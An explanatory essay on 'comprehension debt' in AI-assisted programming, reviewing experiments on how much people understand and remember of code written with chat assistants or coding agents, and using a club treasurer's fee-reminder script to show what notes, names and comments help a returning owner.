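In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) tested what people remember when an AI assistant helps them write code. They gave computer science students, mostly beginners, 30 minutes to solve three short exercises in C. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use a web search without AI. Afterwards, without seeing their code, the students answered ten open questions about general concepts and the details of their own solutions. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

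| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall at once | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line they had submitted, at once | 48% | 85% |
| The same after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |

There are two ways to end up knowing less about a program two days later. One can forget it faster, or one can have learned less in the first place. Ebbinghaus's formula leaves out the second, because it assumes that everybody starts at 100%. Adding a starting level K separates the two:

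```
knowledge after t days = K × e^(-t/s)
```

Someone who learned less has a lower K, and someone who forgets faster has a smaller s. Bergh and Vassar's results suggest that the ChatGPT group had a lower K. That group scored 12 points lower than the other group when tested immediately and 13 points lower after two days, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much their scores fell.

This is weaker evidence about assistants than it looks, since neither group forgot much. The 65-day curve predicts a loss of only 3% over two days, which would lower 53% to about 51% and 41% to about 40%, close to what happened. If assistants did make people forget faster, the difference might take weeks to appear.

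It is also unclear why the ChatGPT group learned less. They spent an average of 16 minutes on the exercises and the others spent 24, so they may have had less time with the code. About half of them pasted the instructions or starter code into ChatGPT and accepted its solution, while the rest wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar didn't compare these subgroups. They also cite an earlier experiment with novices learning Python, in which AI help improved performance but made no significant difference to retention, immediately or a week later.

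An assistant could explain more while it writes the code if owners learn too little, or bring them back to the code from time to time if they forget too fast. More explanation on the first day probably isn't enough for an owner who stays away for ten months. With s = 65, a person who starts at 53% and one who starts at 41% both end up below 1% by then. Regular refreshers might work, judging by the developers with many edits, but a volunteer treasurer is unlikely to study a working script every few weeks in case it breaks.

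### What a returning owner may not know

An assistant that writes for the treasurer can count on them to know what the script is for and how the club's fees work. It shouldn't count on them to know:

- Where everything is. The treasurer finds the script every month, but a successor might not, and neither may know where the script gets the password for the club's email account.
- Which facts about the outside world the code depends on, such as the bank's column headings, the size of the fee and what members type as their reference.
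- How one part affects another, as line 4 affects line 7.
- Why the script does what it does. If a member pays 30 euros, the script treats them as not having paid. Ten months later the treasurer may not remember whether the committee wanted that or the assistant chose it.
- What has changed since the first version, particularly if an agent made the changes.
- How much they have forgotten. A confident treasurer may be wrong, so asking whether they remember the script is a poor way to decide how much to explain.

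No published study appears to have followed owners of assistant-written code over many months. In experiments on such code, participants mostly answer questions on the same day, and the longest delay in the two student experiments with AI was a week. The estimate for the treasurer at ten months is extrapolated from programmers' ratings of how well they remembered files they had edited themselves.

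## Comprehension debt and what people know of code an assistant wrote

Students in Bergh and Vassar's experiment knew less about their C exercises when ChatGPT had helped, even minutes after finishing them. This may not matter much for an exercise nobody will open again, but for someone who has to keep a program running, it adds to their comprehension debt, the gap between what they understand of the code and what they need to understand.

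Other writers define it in nearly the same way. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) describes a growing gap between what a development team knows about its code and what the team needs to understand to maintain and modify it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) includes the understanding that one person or a team needs for any software work, present or future. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) leaves out need and compares how much code exists with how much of it any human understands.

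Dropping it changes the result. On Osmani's version the treasurer's debt is all eight lines of the script, and a script that somebody runs once and deletes carries as much debt as one that runs for years. If need counts, the debt depends on the job. Compare the repair after the bank renamed its column with the change the committee might ask for, letting members pay in two halves:

| What the owner needs to know | Renamed column | Fee in two halves | Does the treasurer know it? |
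|---|---|---|---|
| The payments come from the bank's file | needed | needed | yes |
| The quoted word on line 4 must match a heading in that file | needed | | no |
| What line 4 collects determines who gets an email on line 7 | needed | needed | no |
| Line 3 compares each payment with 60 separately | | needed | no |
| `paid` holds membership numbers and no amounts | | needed | no |

The treasurer is missing two facts needed for the repair and three needed for the change. In practice, they would also need to know how to test the script without emailing the whole club. But they can ignore many details, such as what `set()` means.

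On this definition, the debt can grow while the script stays the same, if the owner forgets something, the club wants something new, or another treasurer takes over. It can also shrink without anybody learning anything, if the club drops the plan for half payments.

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) describes comprehension debt both as a gap of this kind and as learning and maintenance work put off until later. The two are worth separating because equal gaps can take very different amounts of effort to close. A programmer who has never seen the script knows even less about it than the treasurer does, but can close the gap by reading it for a minute.

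### Clean code that nobody understands, ugly code that one person knows

Ward Cunningham, an American programmer, introduced the debt metaphor to software in 1992. A team that ships immature code saves time now but risks quality problems later that can bring its work almost to a standstill. This technical debt is a property of the code, and a team repays it by rewriting that code.

Suppose a coding agent rebuilds the club's script as a 600-line program with sensible names, a conventional structure and tests that all pass. The technical debt is low because a professional reviewer finds nothing to complain about, but the comprehension debt is high because nobody at the club could say which part works out who has paid. Osmani considers this more dangerous than slow, tangled code, whose owners get plenty of warning, because people become falsely confident when code is tidy and its tests pass.

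The example also shows that comprehension debt depends on who has to understand the code. "Nobody understands this program" may only mean that nobody has read it yet. The professionals in Borg and colleagues' experiment extended AI-assisted code that they had never seen, with no measurable loss of speed. If the club could call on one of them, its debt would be easy to clear.

Now suppose the previous treasurer wrote her own script over six years. It has variables called `x2` and `tmp_new`, and the fee of 60 euros appears in five places. She knows all five, so when the fee rises to 65, she updates them in a few minutes. The code has a lot of technical debt, but she has almost no comprehension debt.

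When the owner hands the script to her successor, comprehension debt jumps even though the code hasn't changed. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, describes a similar problem on her website in small startups, where everyone may understand the project well but nothing is documented for future team members.

The definition separates the two debts, but they still affect each other. The successor has to learn five places where the fee appears, when a better program would have had only one. Some of the practitioners Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed describe a loop in which needlessly complex code is harder to understand, and people who don't understand it don't notice that the complexity is needless.

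### Intellectual debt, lost skill and lost team knowledge

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, wrote in 2019 about intellectual debt, which people build up by using an answer that works without knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it relieves pain. Machine learning adds to this debt, because people can get good predictions from a trained model without having a theory of the thing it predicts. With intellectual debt, the missing explanation may not exist anywhere, and finding it takes research, whereas any Python programmer can explain the treasurer's script.

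Comprehension debt is separate from loss of skill, which affects what a person can do in general. A programmer could keep all their skill and still know nothing about the script an agent wrote yesterday, and the treasurer has no programming skill to lose. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) used the phrase "cognitive debt" for something close to loss of skill. The study measured the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, and the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. In a final session with 18 of the participants, people who had used ChatGPT remained less engaged when they had to write without it.

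Storey (2026), a blog post that popularized the term "cognitive debt" among programmers, is about lost team knowledge. It starts from the argument Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made in the 1980s that a program includes both its source code and a theory in its developers' minds. The theory covers what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how they could change it. Usually, several people on a team each hold part of this theory.

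By the seventh or eighth week of an entrepreneurship course, one group of students could no longer make a simple change without breaking something else. They blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) defined cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between a system's changing structure and the team's shared understanding of how and why it works.

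A team can manage with members who don't understand parts of the program, as long as somebody does and the others know whom to ask. Tavantzis and colleagues say the problem starts when nobody else understands the parts that a member doesn't. A club with one treasurer is in that position from the first day.

Storey also distinguishes intent debt, which Fowler (2026) sums up in *Fragments* as goals and constraints that people have recorded poorly or not kept up to date. If nobody wrote down why the script doesn't count a payment of 30 euros, the club has intent debt, and even a programmer who understands every line can't tell whether the script leaves it out on purpose or by mistake.

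### Who named it

Writers disagree about where the term "comprehension debt" came from. Ahmad credits Jason Gorman, a software trainer who published a blog post about it on 30 September 2025. An unsigned web page, *Comprehension Debt*, credits Arvid Kahl, a software entrepreneur who drew on Naur's essay. A note with the same title on a personal website dates the term to discussions in 2026, but Gorman's post is earlier than that. His is the earliest of these uses with a firm date, though that doesn't prove he was first.

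The term "cognitive debt" is a little older. Kosmyna and colleagues used it in their 2025 study of essay writers, which came out before Gorman's post. By October of that year programmers were applying it to their own work, and that month Simon Willison posted on his blog a quotation about the "cognitive debt" of coding with language models (Willison, 2025). Storey never claimed to have coined the term, which her first post describes as "gaining traction recently". It spread quickly afterwards. Of the 76 texts that Tavantzis and colleagues collected, from February 2025 to September 2026, 16 date from March 2026, the month after that post.

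"Comprehension debt" and "cognitive debt" overlap so much that a writer's choice between them means little. Osmani uses them interchangeably. Some practitioners reserve "comprehension debt" for one person's gap in understanding and "cognitive debt" for a team's, but Ahmad uses "comprehension debt" for teams.

### Planted errors in three kinds of code

Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig measured individual programmers' comprehension debt in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (November 2026). Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers, all of whom knew at least basic Java. The study used three small tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the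 third.

Nobody told the participants that a test of understanding would follow. Once a participant's two solutions had passed automatic tests, an experimenter planted four errors in each, such as a number that was off by one, a reversed condition or a plus in place of a minus. The experimenter also planted five errors in a ready-made solution for the task that the participant had only read about. The participants then searched all three pieces of code for the errors, without running anything or looking anything up.

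| | Own code | Code made with the chat assistant | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Seconds per error found (modelled) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of these finds that came from memory of the code | 59.3% | 34.3% | |

The seconds come from a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. It works with logarithms, so a few very slow searches don't dominate. The plain averages are 37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds, in the same order. From the modelled figures:

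```
chat assistant / own code    = 41.6 / 32.5 = 1.28
unseen code / chat assistant = 87.2 / 41.6 = 2.10
unseen code / own code       = 87.2 / 32.5 = 2.68
```

Participants took 2.68 times as long with unseen code as with their own, or 168% longer. One sentence in the paper reverses the comparison and gives the difference as 268%.

By these figures, participants who prompted for code and fitted it in learned most of what they would have learned by writing it themselves, at least for a single method. On errors found, assisted code scored 13.1 points above unseen code and self-written code scored 21.6 points above it, which puts assisted code about 61% of the way from unseen to self-written. On time, it was about 83% of the way.

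The difference between self-written and assisted code is less certain than the difference between assisted and unseen code. Its p-value was 0.043, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, while the other's was far below it. The first difference still had a practical effect, since participants missed 11.5% of the errors in their own code and 20% of those in the assisted code.

Writing the code took an average of 14 and a half minutes with the assistant and almost 25 minutes without it. The later search took two and a half minutes for assisted code and two minutes for self-written code. Saving about ten minutes of writing is well worth an extra half minute of searching, if the extra missed errors don't matter and people don't lose that half minute again every time they return to the code.

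Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how people tested the code, so they don't seem to have spent any of the ten minutes checking it more thoroughly. Ten participants admitted to checking the assisted code only superficially. One stopped as soon as the tests passed, and called it "a problem for my future self". Oertel and colleagues also found that participants who relied more on the assistant, by keeping more of the generated lines or pasting more of the task description into their prompts, took longer per error afterwards. Those who did both were slower still.

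The experiment probably understates the gap for current assistants and real programs. Each solution was one method, the test came in the same session, and the assistant was a fairly small model running on the researchers' own computer. In all ten trial runs, its first attempt at the grade calculator was wrong, so participants had to step in. A stronger model would have given them less reason to look at the code. Oertel and colleagues point out that it might also have written code closer to what participants expected, which would narrow the gap.

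Searching for errors is only one part of maintenance. It depends heavily on memory, as the last row of the table shows, and ten months would remove most of the advantage that memory gives.

### Students who built a game with an agent

*(Im)Paired Programming*, by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, tested in July 2026 how using a coding agent affects people's knowledge of their own program. The researchers gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a small website with a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn, and a full row or column wins.

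Half of them worked with an agent that edited their files, showed them each change to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other half had a restricted chat assistant built on the same model, GPT-4.1. It had no access to the student's code, wouldn't write parts of the game, and gave only generic snippets a few lines long. An ordinary chat assistant would have written the whole game on request. The study effectively compares people who handed over the writing with people who did most of it themselves with help on syntax.

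The agent's users finished faster, and their websites met more of the requirements. The students then took a surprise quiz of 12 questions about their own code, without being able to open it. Balepur and colleagues had a stronger model write the questions from each student's files, and checked samples of them by hand. The results below include Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.8 or more counts as large.

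| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Restricted chat assistant | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

When asked which of two snippets they had submitted minutes earlier, the agent's users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The students who had written their own code almost never got it wrong.

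But there was no gap on the questions closest to maintenance, which asked what would happen after a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent leaves people with a fair idea of how the website behaves but a poor idea of the code behind it. Each of these questions also displayed the relevant code, so students who could read JavaScript may have worked out the answer without already knowing it. Recognising a snippet from memory is of limited use to an owner who can open the file. On this evidence alone, one could doubt that the lost knowledge matters.

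The extension task is a better test of that. Students had 20 minutes to add another way to win, colour the two players' symbols and build a reset button. Everybody now had the restricted chat assistant, so nobody could have it write the code for them. The two groups scored about the same.

At first sight this is good news for agents, since their users knew less and did no worse. But they had also started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues allowed for the quality of the first website in a regression, the agent's users did worse than the others. A student's scores on the first website and on the questions both predicted how well they extended it. A simplified model splits the agent's overall effect on the extension score, which runs from 0 to 1, into its parts:

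```
through better starting code:    +0.177
through weaker comprehension:    -0.204
by any other route:              +0.065
total:                           +0.038
```

Each of the top two figures is the agent's effect on either the first website or comprehension, multiplied by that factor's association with the extension score. The total is indistinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better.

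This is a plausible explanation for why two large differences led to no visible one, but it is less solid than the comprehension scores. Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned the assistants but not how well students understood the code, so students who understood more may have been better at extending code for some other reason. The model does adjust for their scores on a background quiz. The agent's users were also new to the restricted chat assistant and had a five-minute warm-up with it, while the others had used it throughout the first task.

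Among students who used the agent, those the background quiz identified as beginners handed in websites as good as those of experienced students, but understood their own less well. An owner therefore can't judge from a program's quality how well they will be able to maintain it.

Most of the agent's users seemed to know that they had given up some understanding. They rated their own understanding lower than the other group rated theirs, and these ratings tracked the measured scores. They still preferred the agent, as did the students who had used the restricted assistant. Asked to rate each as a choice for future tasks on a scale from 1 to 5, those students gave the restricted assistant 2.7 and the agent 3.9. The option to switch between the two scored 4.1. One student asked what the point of learning it all was if the AI could build it.

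This preference is reasonable for a game that nobody will touch again, but less so for the treasurer, unless an assistant can also do all the repairs.

### Learning a library and knowing a program

People often cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, as evidence of comprehension debt. In it, 52 software engineers learned a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. By Osmani's account, the two groups took about the same time, but the AI group then averaged 50% on a quiz and the other group 67%. The difference was largest on questions about debugging. Osmani also reports that developers who had AI write the code for them scored below 40%, while those who used it to ask questions about concepts scored above 65%.

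The quiz tested understanding of the library, a skill that transfers to other programs. Knowing one's own code is narrower. A skilled programmer who takes over the treasurer's script knows nothing about it at first, while the previous treasurer knew her tangled program by heart but might have struggled to write a different one. Balepur and colleagues also distinguish between acquiring skills that generalise and being able to reason about one's own program.

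Skill does make the debt easier to repay, since the engineers who learned the library properly would read any program built on it faster. For the treasurer, though, learning Python would take far more work than learning the two facts that the repair requires. Shen and Tamkin's result matters more to people who want to become programmers, or remain good ones, than to an owner who only wants the club's emails to go out.

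### How the debt builds up

The experiments measured people's knowledge within a few hours of their first look at a task. Ahmad followed a longer stretch, using 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden. In teams of four to six, they spent eight weeks building an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting, with no restrictions on AI tools. Ahmad identified four ways in which they fell behind their own code:

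- They accepted code without understanding it. Typically a student pasted a whole layout file into ChatGPT, described the arrangement they wanted and used whatever came back.
- They asked about isolated fragments, so the assistant's answers didn't fit the rest of the project and needed reworking by someone who understood both.
- They came to rely on the assistant and put less effort into reading documentation and tracing errors themselves.
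- They failed to notice mistakes in the output, because noticing them took the knowledge they had gone to the assistant for.

Problems often appeared one or more two-week sprints later. One student's generated code worked well until it needed changes, when the student struggled to understand even the simplest syntax. The treasurer's case follows the same pattern more slowly, over ten months.

The item about fragments is somewhat doubtful, because people have to adapt code that doesn't fit, and adapting it teaches them something. Another student in Ahmad's study remarked that generated code is hard to integrate if you don't understand it. Anyone who uses a chat assistant therefore has to understand some of the code, but an agent that can read the whole project and edit the files removes that need. Ahmad describes assistants with access to the project as a partial remedy. They do help with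 the quality of the code, but they could leave its owner knowing less about it.

Some students used the same tools and kept up with their code. They asked for explanations, or rewrote generated code until they were sure they understood it before adding it to the project. Ahmad concludes that assistants amplify the attitude people bring to them, whether hurry or curiosity. The diaries can't confirm this, because they contain only what students chose to report, and nobody tested what the students understood. A student who described being curious but didn't understand the code would look the same in the diaries as one who understood it.

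Professionals describe much the same course of events. The 76 texts that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed are mostly articles by practitioners, published between February 2025 and September 2026. These writers blame the habit of accepting output that looks polished, agents that produce code faster than anyone can absorb it, deadlines, and reviews that used to be conversations between colleagues and now only check that the tests pass. When a session ends, whatever the agent worked out about the program is lost unless somebody wrote it down.

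The debt can then stay hidden until a program breaks or needs a change. One practitioner contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Others in the review object that this isn't new and that AI only amplifies bad engineering habits. They have a point, since programmers have long copied code they didn't fully understand, but the treasurer has no engineering habits to fall back on.

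Tavantzis and colleagues don't count how common each complaint is, because people who publish articles about AI are unlikely to be typical developers. The accounts are more useful as descriptions of how comprehension debt builds up. Willison (2026) describes prompting entire features into existence on some ambitious projects without reviewing the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he no longer had a firm idea of what his projects could do, and each additional feature became harder to reason about. His decades of experience evidently didn't protect him from comprehension debt, though they should make it much easier for him to regain his understanding.

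### What taking part in the writing does

In experiments by Bergh and Vassar, Oertel and colleagues, and Balepur and colleagues, people who wrote less of the code themselves knew less about it. The three experiments used different languages, assistants and tests, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, Oertel and colleagues mention an experiment by Alakmeh and others, with 21 participants, that found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI, although those who let the AI direct their work struggled to explain it.

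People seem to learn more about code the more they take part in writing it. Those who prompted a chat assistant, judged its answer and fitted it in learned much more than those who only read the task description. Reviewing an agent's changes seems to help too, but less than writing. Averaged over the four types of question, Balepur and colleagues' restricted-assistant group scored about 84%. Among the agent's users, the seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%, and the six who typed their next request without responding to the changes averaged 62%. The careful reviewers also had more background knowledge, so part of the difference existed before the agent wrote anything.

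None of the experiments shows why writing code helps. The benefit may come from making the decisions, from making and fixing mistakes, or simply from the time spent. In both Oertel and colleagues' experiment and Bergh and Vassar's, the people without an assistant spent at least 50% longer on the tasks. If the benefit comes from the time, an owner could get it by spending those extra minutes reading the code. But five of Oertel and colleagues' participants credited their own earlier mistakes with showing them where to look for errors, and an owner who only reads the code doesn't make those mistakes.

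The participants in these experiments could all program. The treasurer can't write the script or review a change to it line by line, so they can't participate in the ways the experiments tested. They could still help decide what the script should do, such as whether a payment of 30 euros counts and whether a member who mistyped their number should get a reminder. An owner who had settled these questions with the assistant would know more about how the script behaves, which is the one area where the agent's users in Balepur and colleagues' study did not fall behind. They would still not know about the column heading on line 4 unless the assistant pointed it out.

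## Notes and comments that help a returning owner

An assistant could write down the fact about the column heading when it writes the script, so the treasurer can find it ten months later. Peter Naur, who argued that a program exists partly in its developers' minds, expected little from such notes. *Programming as Theory Building* describes documentation as an "auxiliary, secondary product" of what programmers know. That may be fair for a team whose members stay and talk to each other, but the treasurer never had that knowledge and, without notes, could recover only part of it from the code.

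### What a reader can't get from the code

This table covers the eight lines of the script. A "skilled reader" here is a programmer, or an assistant that can open the file.

| Question | Usual place for the answer | What a skilled reader can recover from the code | What disappears if nobody writes it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Names and comments | Nearly everything | That `"Reference"` is the bank's word and that members type their number there |
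| Why does it do that? | Decision records | That a payment of 30 euros doesn't count | Whether the committee wanted that |
| How does one run, stop and undo it? | Operating notes | That it reads `bank.csv` and sends emails | Where to download the file, and what to do after a wrong email |
| What must stay true? | Tests | That it looks up two columns by name | Which results the club relies on, such as no reminders to people who have paid |

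Most arguments about comments concern the kind in the first row, which a skilled reader can most easily do without. The treasurer would lose more without them, though an assistant could explain the lines at any time.

The second row is about what Storey calls intent debt. A decision record, a short dated entry that gives a choice and the reason for it, would prevent it. One sentence would be enough for the payment of 30 euros.

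Tests are small programs that run the code on invented data and check the result. They help the treasurer less than they seem to. Suppose the assistant wrote a test with two invented members, one of whom has paid, that expects exactly one email. Someone then makes the tempting but wrong repair of replacing `row["Reference"]` with `row.get("Reference")`. The test still passes because its invented bank file has the old heading, but on the bank's real file the code emails the whole club. A better safeguard would be a check inside the script that stops it before it sends anything if no payment in the bank's file matches any member.

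A check like that also runs even if the owner doesn't understand it. A master's thesis by Yu at Delft found that experience using tests is essential to understanding and extending a test suite, and the treasurer has no such experience.

### Experiments on comments and names

Ruven Brooks (1982), in *A theoretical analysis of the role of documentation in the comprehension of computer programs*, explains that a reader has to connect the problem (fees, members, deadlines) with the program (rows, sets, loops). He had already argued in 1978 that comments should bridge the two, according to Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) in *The effect of comments on program comprehension*. By that standard, a comment that only restates a line of code in English is poor.

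An experiment from the same year gives this some support. *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation* (Shneiderman, 1982) describes testing 57 students on a 223-line program that managed lists of items. All the students had the code and the format of its commands. A third also had a page and a half of pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps in loose English, and another third had a diagram of the four tables in which the program kept its data. The diagram group had the highest average on each of the 15 questions, even those about the order of steps. Pseudocode made no significant difference.

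Shneiderman argues that documentation helps when it gives readers a framework they can't easily get from the code. Pseudocode mostly repeats the code. For the treasurer's script, a sample row from the bank's file and a line explaining that `paid` holds membership numbers would serve the same purpose as the diagram.

Other experiments on comments disagree with one another. *Commenting Source Code*, by Nielebock, Krolikowski and colleagues, lists ten, published between 1978 and 2016. One found that comments helped with modular code, and another that they helped only with non-modular code. A study of 36 professionals found no effect. In an experiment with 18 students and 12 professionals, comments helped the students but not the professionals, who tended to ignore them. According to *Commenting Source Code*, the 104 students in Börstler and Paech's *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in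 Software Readability and Comprehension* (2016) found commented code more readable but did not understand it significantly better.

Nielebock and colleagues then ran a larger experiment of their own. They recruited 277 people online, 227 of them professionals, for nine small Java tasks that involved using, extending or repairing code. Each person saw code with no comments, with comments on particular lines, or with a description at the top of each method. Comments made almost no difference to correctness or speed. There were two significant exceptions, and both went against comments:

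- Professionals solved one task correctly more often when it had no comments. The comments there explained "prefix" and "suffix", but the variables had meaningless names, so readers may have attached the words to the wrong variables.
- Novices took longer on another task when the description referred them to the documentation of a standard Java class. They may have gone off to study it.

Only 66 people finished all nine tasks. No piece of code was longer than 27 lines, so the result covers short code that people could simply read.

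Abdelsalam and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to read 12 short Java programs, some with comments and some without, and write down what each would print. Comments helped on five programs, hurt on four and made little difference on three. On the program that lists prime numbers, comments raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 100% and cut the average time from 339 seconds to 189. On one that finds a peak in a list, correct answers fell from 70% to 30% and the time rose from 191 seconds to 272. Only about ten students saw each version, so some of these differences must be due to chance. Overall, the students rated the comments as helpful.

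The researchers had commented nearly every line, partly to make the eye tracking precise, and had removed meaningful names. Few programmers would write code like that. More importantly, participants in both studies could in principle find every answer in the code, so a comment could only save them work or distract them. Neither experiment tested comments containing information that a reader can't recover from the code, such as most of the last column in the table above.

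A comment also helps more when the owner already knows what it refers to. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that labels naming the algorithm in use helped people understand code. Such a label works because a programmer who sees "binary search" remembers how it goes, whereas the treasurer would have to look it up.

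There is less evidence on names in these studies, but it is more consistent. The ten experiments include one from 1996 with 89 students, which concluded that both comments and good names make programs easier to understand. Nielebock and colleagues' participants considered good names more helpful than comments. A name can even do part of a comment's job:

```
BANK_REFERENCE_COLUMN = "Reference"   # must match the heading in bank.csv
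```

If line 4 used this name, the treasurer would have a fair chance of finding the word to change without understanding the line.

Chin and Holmes (2026) report that studies of which features make code easier to understand often contradict each other, even when they use similar methods or data. They add that most of these experiments used short, artificial code and small groups of students. The experiments therefore don't show whether comments help in general.

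### Shorter code with fewer comments

Balepur and colleagues found some evidence against comments in a study of people who worked with a coding agent. The 27 students who had built the game with the agent did better on the quiz when their main file had fewer lines, a lower volume (the measure that Posnett and colleagues used) and a smaller share of comment lines. Balepur and colleagues suggest that concise code is easier to understand when it has no distracting comments.

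The paper calls the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't show that comments harm understanding. Students answered the quiz without their files, seeing only the snippets in the questions. The quiz therefore mostly tested what they had learned while building the game, and comments written for a later reader had little chance to help.

The students also weren't randomly assigned files with more or fewer comments. A student who knows JavaScript might ask for less code, or delete comments they don't need, and would score well on the quiz anyway. Balepur and colleagues fitted a separate model for each property because the properties tend to vary together, so the models can't separate the effect of comments from the effects of length or skill.

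If the treasurer's script gains one comment, explaining that the word in quotation marks must match the bank's heading, its comment lines go from none to one in nine, or 11%. A model fitted to the students' files would then predict slightly worse understanding, although the comment gives the treasurer the fact they need for the repair.

Some of the same students praised comments after the extension task, in which they could open their code. Two said the comments made the task easier, two credited the division into parts, and one credited the function names. Another said the comments made it easy to see where to add features, but that understanding everything was much harder without having fully reviewed the code.

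Self-reports are weak evidence, especially since the students in Abdelsalam and colleagues' study liked comments that didn't help them. But the two findings are consistent if comments help people find a place in the code without helping them understand it. The treasurer mostly needs help finding the right place.

### Comments that are no longer true

A comment can also mislead, because nothing forces it to change when the code does. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) describes iComment, a tool that compares comments with code. Its makers ran it on Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache, and developers confirmed many of the mismatches it found. In Mozilla, two outdated comments had led to a new bug in later versions. This is only an illustration, but a study of three other large projects, FreeBSD, PostgreSQL and Eclipse, also linked the way developers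 update comments to later bugs.

Some comments go out of date because the work they describe is finished. *Are your comments outdated?* (2024) gives the example of TODO notes, which programmers write to mark pending work and then forget to remove.

*Comments Density*, lecture slides by yegor256, quotes research by Beat Fluri and colleagues in which 97% of comment changes came in the same revision as the related code change. If someone overlooks a comment in that revision, it will probably stay wrong.

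An assistant can reduce this risk by writing comments that are likely to stay true after a change. A comment that restates a line may become false whenever someone edits the line. If the bank renames its column, "The bank's column is called Reference" becomes false just when the treasurer needs it, but "This word must match the heading in the bank's file" is still true.

### Files written for a coding agent

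Many projects now also contain notes for coding agents. Several agents read a text file called AGENTS.md when they start work on a project, and Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md. People use these files to record the commands that build and test the program, the layout of the files, and rules such as "never edit this folder".

An agent at the start of a session resembles a returning owner, since it can open the code but remembers nothing about writing it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested in September what such a reader needs. They built 75 chains of five programming tasks on established Python libraries, in which later tasks could build on functions the agent had written for earlier ones. Each task began with a fresh session, while the agent's earlier code stayed in the project. In one part of the study, they varied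 what the agent received about its earlier work:

| What the agent received | Own earlier functions it reused | Chains with a rewritten copy by the last task | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| A short list of the functions and what each does | 67.8% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| The complete source code | 29.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

Although the full source contained everything in the list and more, giving it to the agent helped no more than giving the agent nothing. The agent passed about the same share of tests each time, so the test results alone would not have shown that duplicates were accumulating.

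Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like, because the list also encouraged the agent to reuse the functions and the source code came with no such advice. This part of the study used a single model, Qwen3.7-plus, and did not test AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md files. Agents given the list opened about half as many files as agents given no information, and they reused less of the library's own code, which the list didn't cover (50.5% against 58.9%). So a short note may lead its reader to overlook whatever it leaves out.

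The treasurer and an agent both need the facts that aren't in the code, such as the committee's decisions, and both should know that a test run must never send real emails. But an agent reads its file at the start of every session, whereas the treasurer reads theirs perhaps once a year, with an error on the screen. Only the treasurer needs to know where to click. For a 600-line program, an agent would benefit from a list of functions, but in a shared file that list would make it harder for the treasurer to find the paragraph they need.

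One page is enough for eight lines. For anything bigger, it is probably better to keep a separate page for the owner and instruct the agent, in its own file, to read that page first and correct it whenever a change makes it wrong.

### Half a page for the treasurer

Here is a note the assistant could have written in January if it had also given the script a practice mode, which lists the members who would get a reminder without sending anything.

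```
LATE FEE REMINDERS                      Last checked: 10 January 2026

Emails every member who has not paid the 60 euro fee.

EVERY MONTH
1. Download the payments file from the bank's website. Save it in
   the Fees folder as bank.csv, replacing the old one.
2. Double-click PRACTICE. It lists who would get an email.
3. If the list looks right, double-click SEND.
   Emails go out at once. You cannot take them back.

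IF IT STOPS WITH KeyError: 'Reference' OR KeyError: 'Amount'
The bank has renamed that column. Open bank.csv and find the new
name in the top row. Type it into late_fees.py in place of the old
one, keeping the quotation marks. Then run PRACTICE again.

IF THE PRACTICE LIST HAS NEARLY EVERYONE ON IT
Do not send. The script is not finding the payments.

WHAT WE DECIDED
Part payments count as unpaid (committee, January 2026).
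Members who mistype their number get a reminder anyway.

ANYTHING ELSE
Give an assistant this page, late_fees.py and the error message.
```

The instruction "Open bank.csv and find the new name in the top row" and the sentence after it let the treasurer handle the renamed column. They connect something the treasurer can see in a spreadsheet with one word in the script, so the treasurer can fix line 4 without knowing what a set or a loop is. The note leaves out line numbers because adding or deleting a line above line 4 would change them.

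The treasurer also didn't know that what line 4 collects determines who gets an email on line 7. The note covers this by warning about a list with nearly everyone on it. If an assistant suggests the bad repair with `row.get`, the treasurer will see the entire club listed in the practice run.

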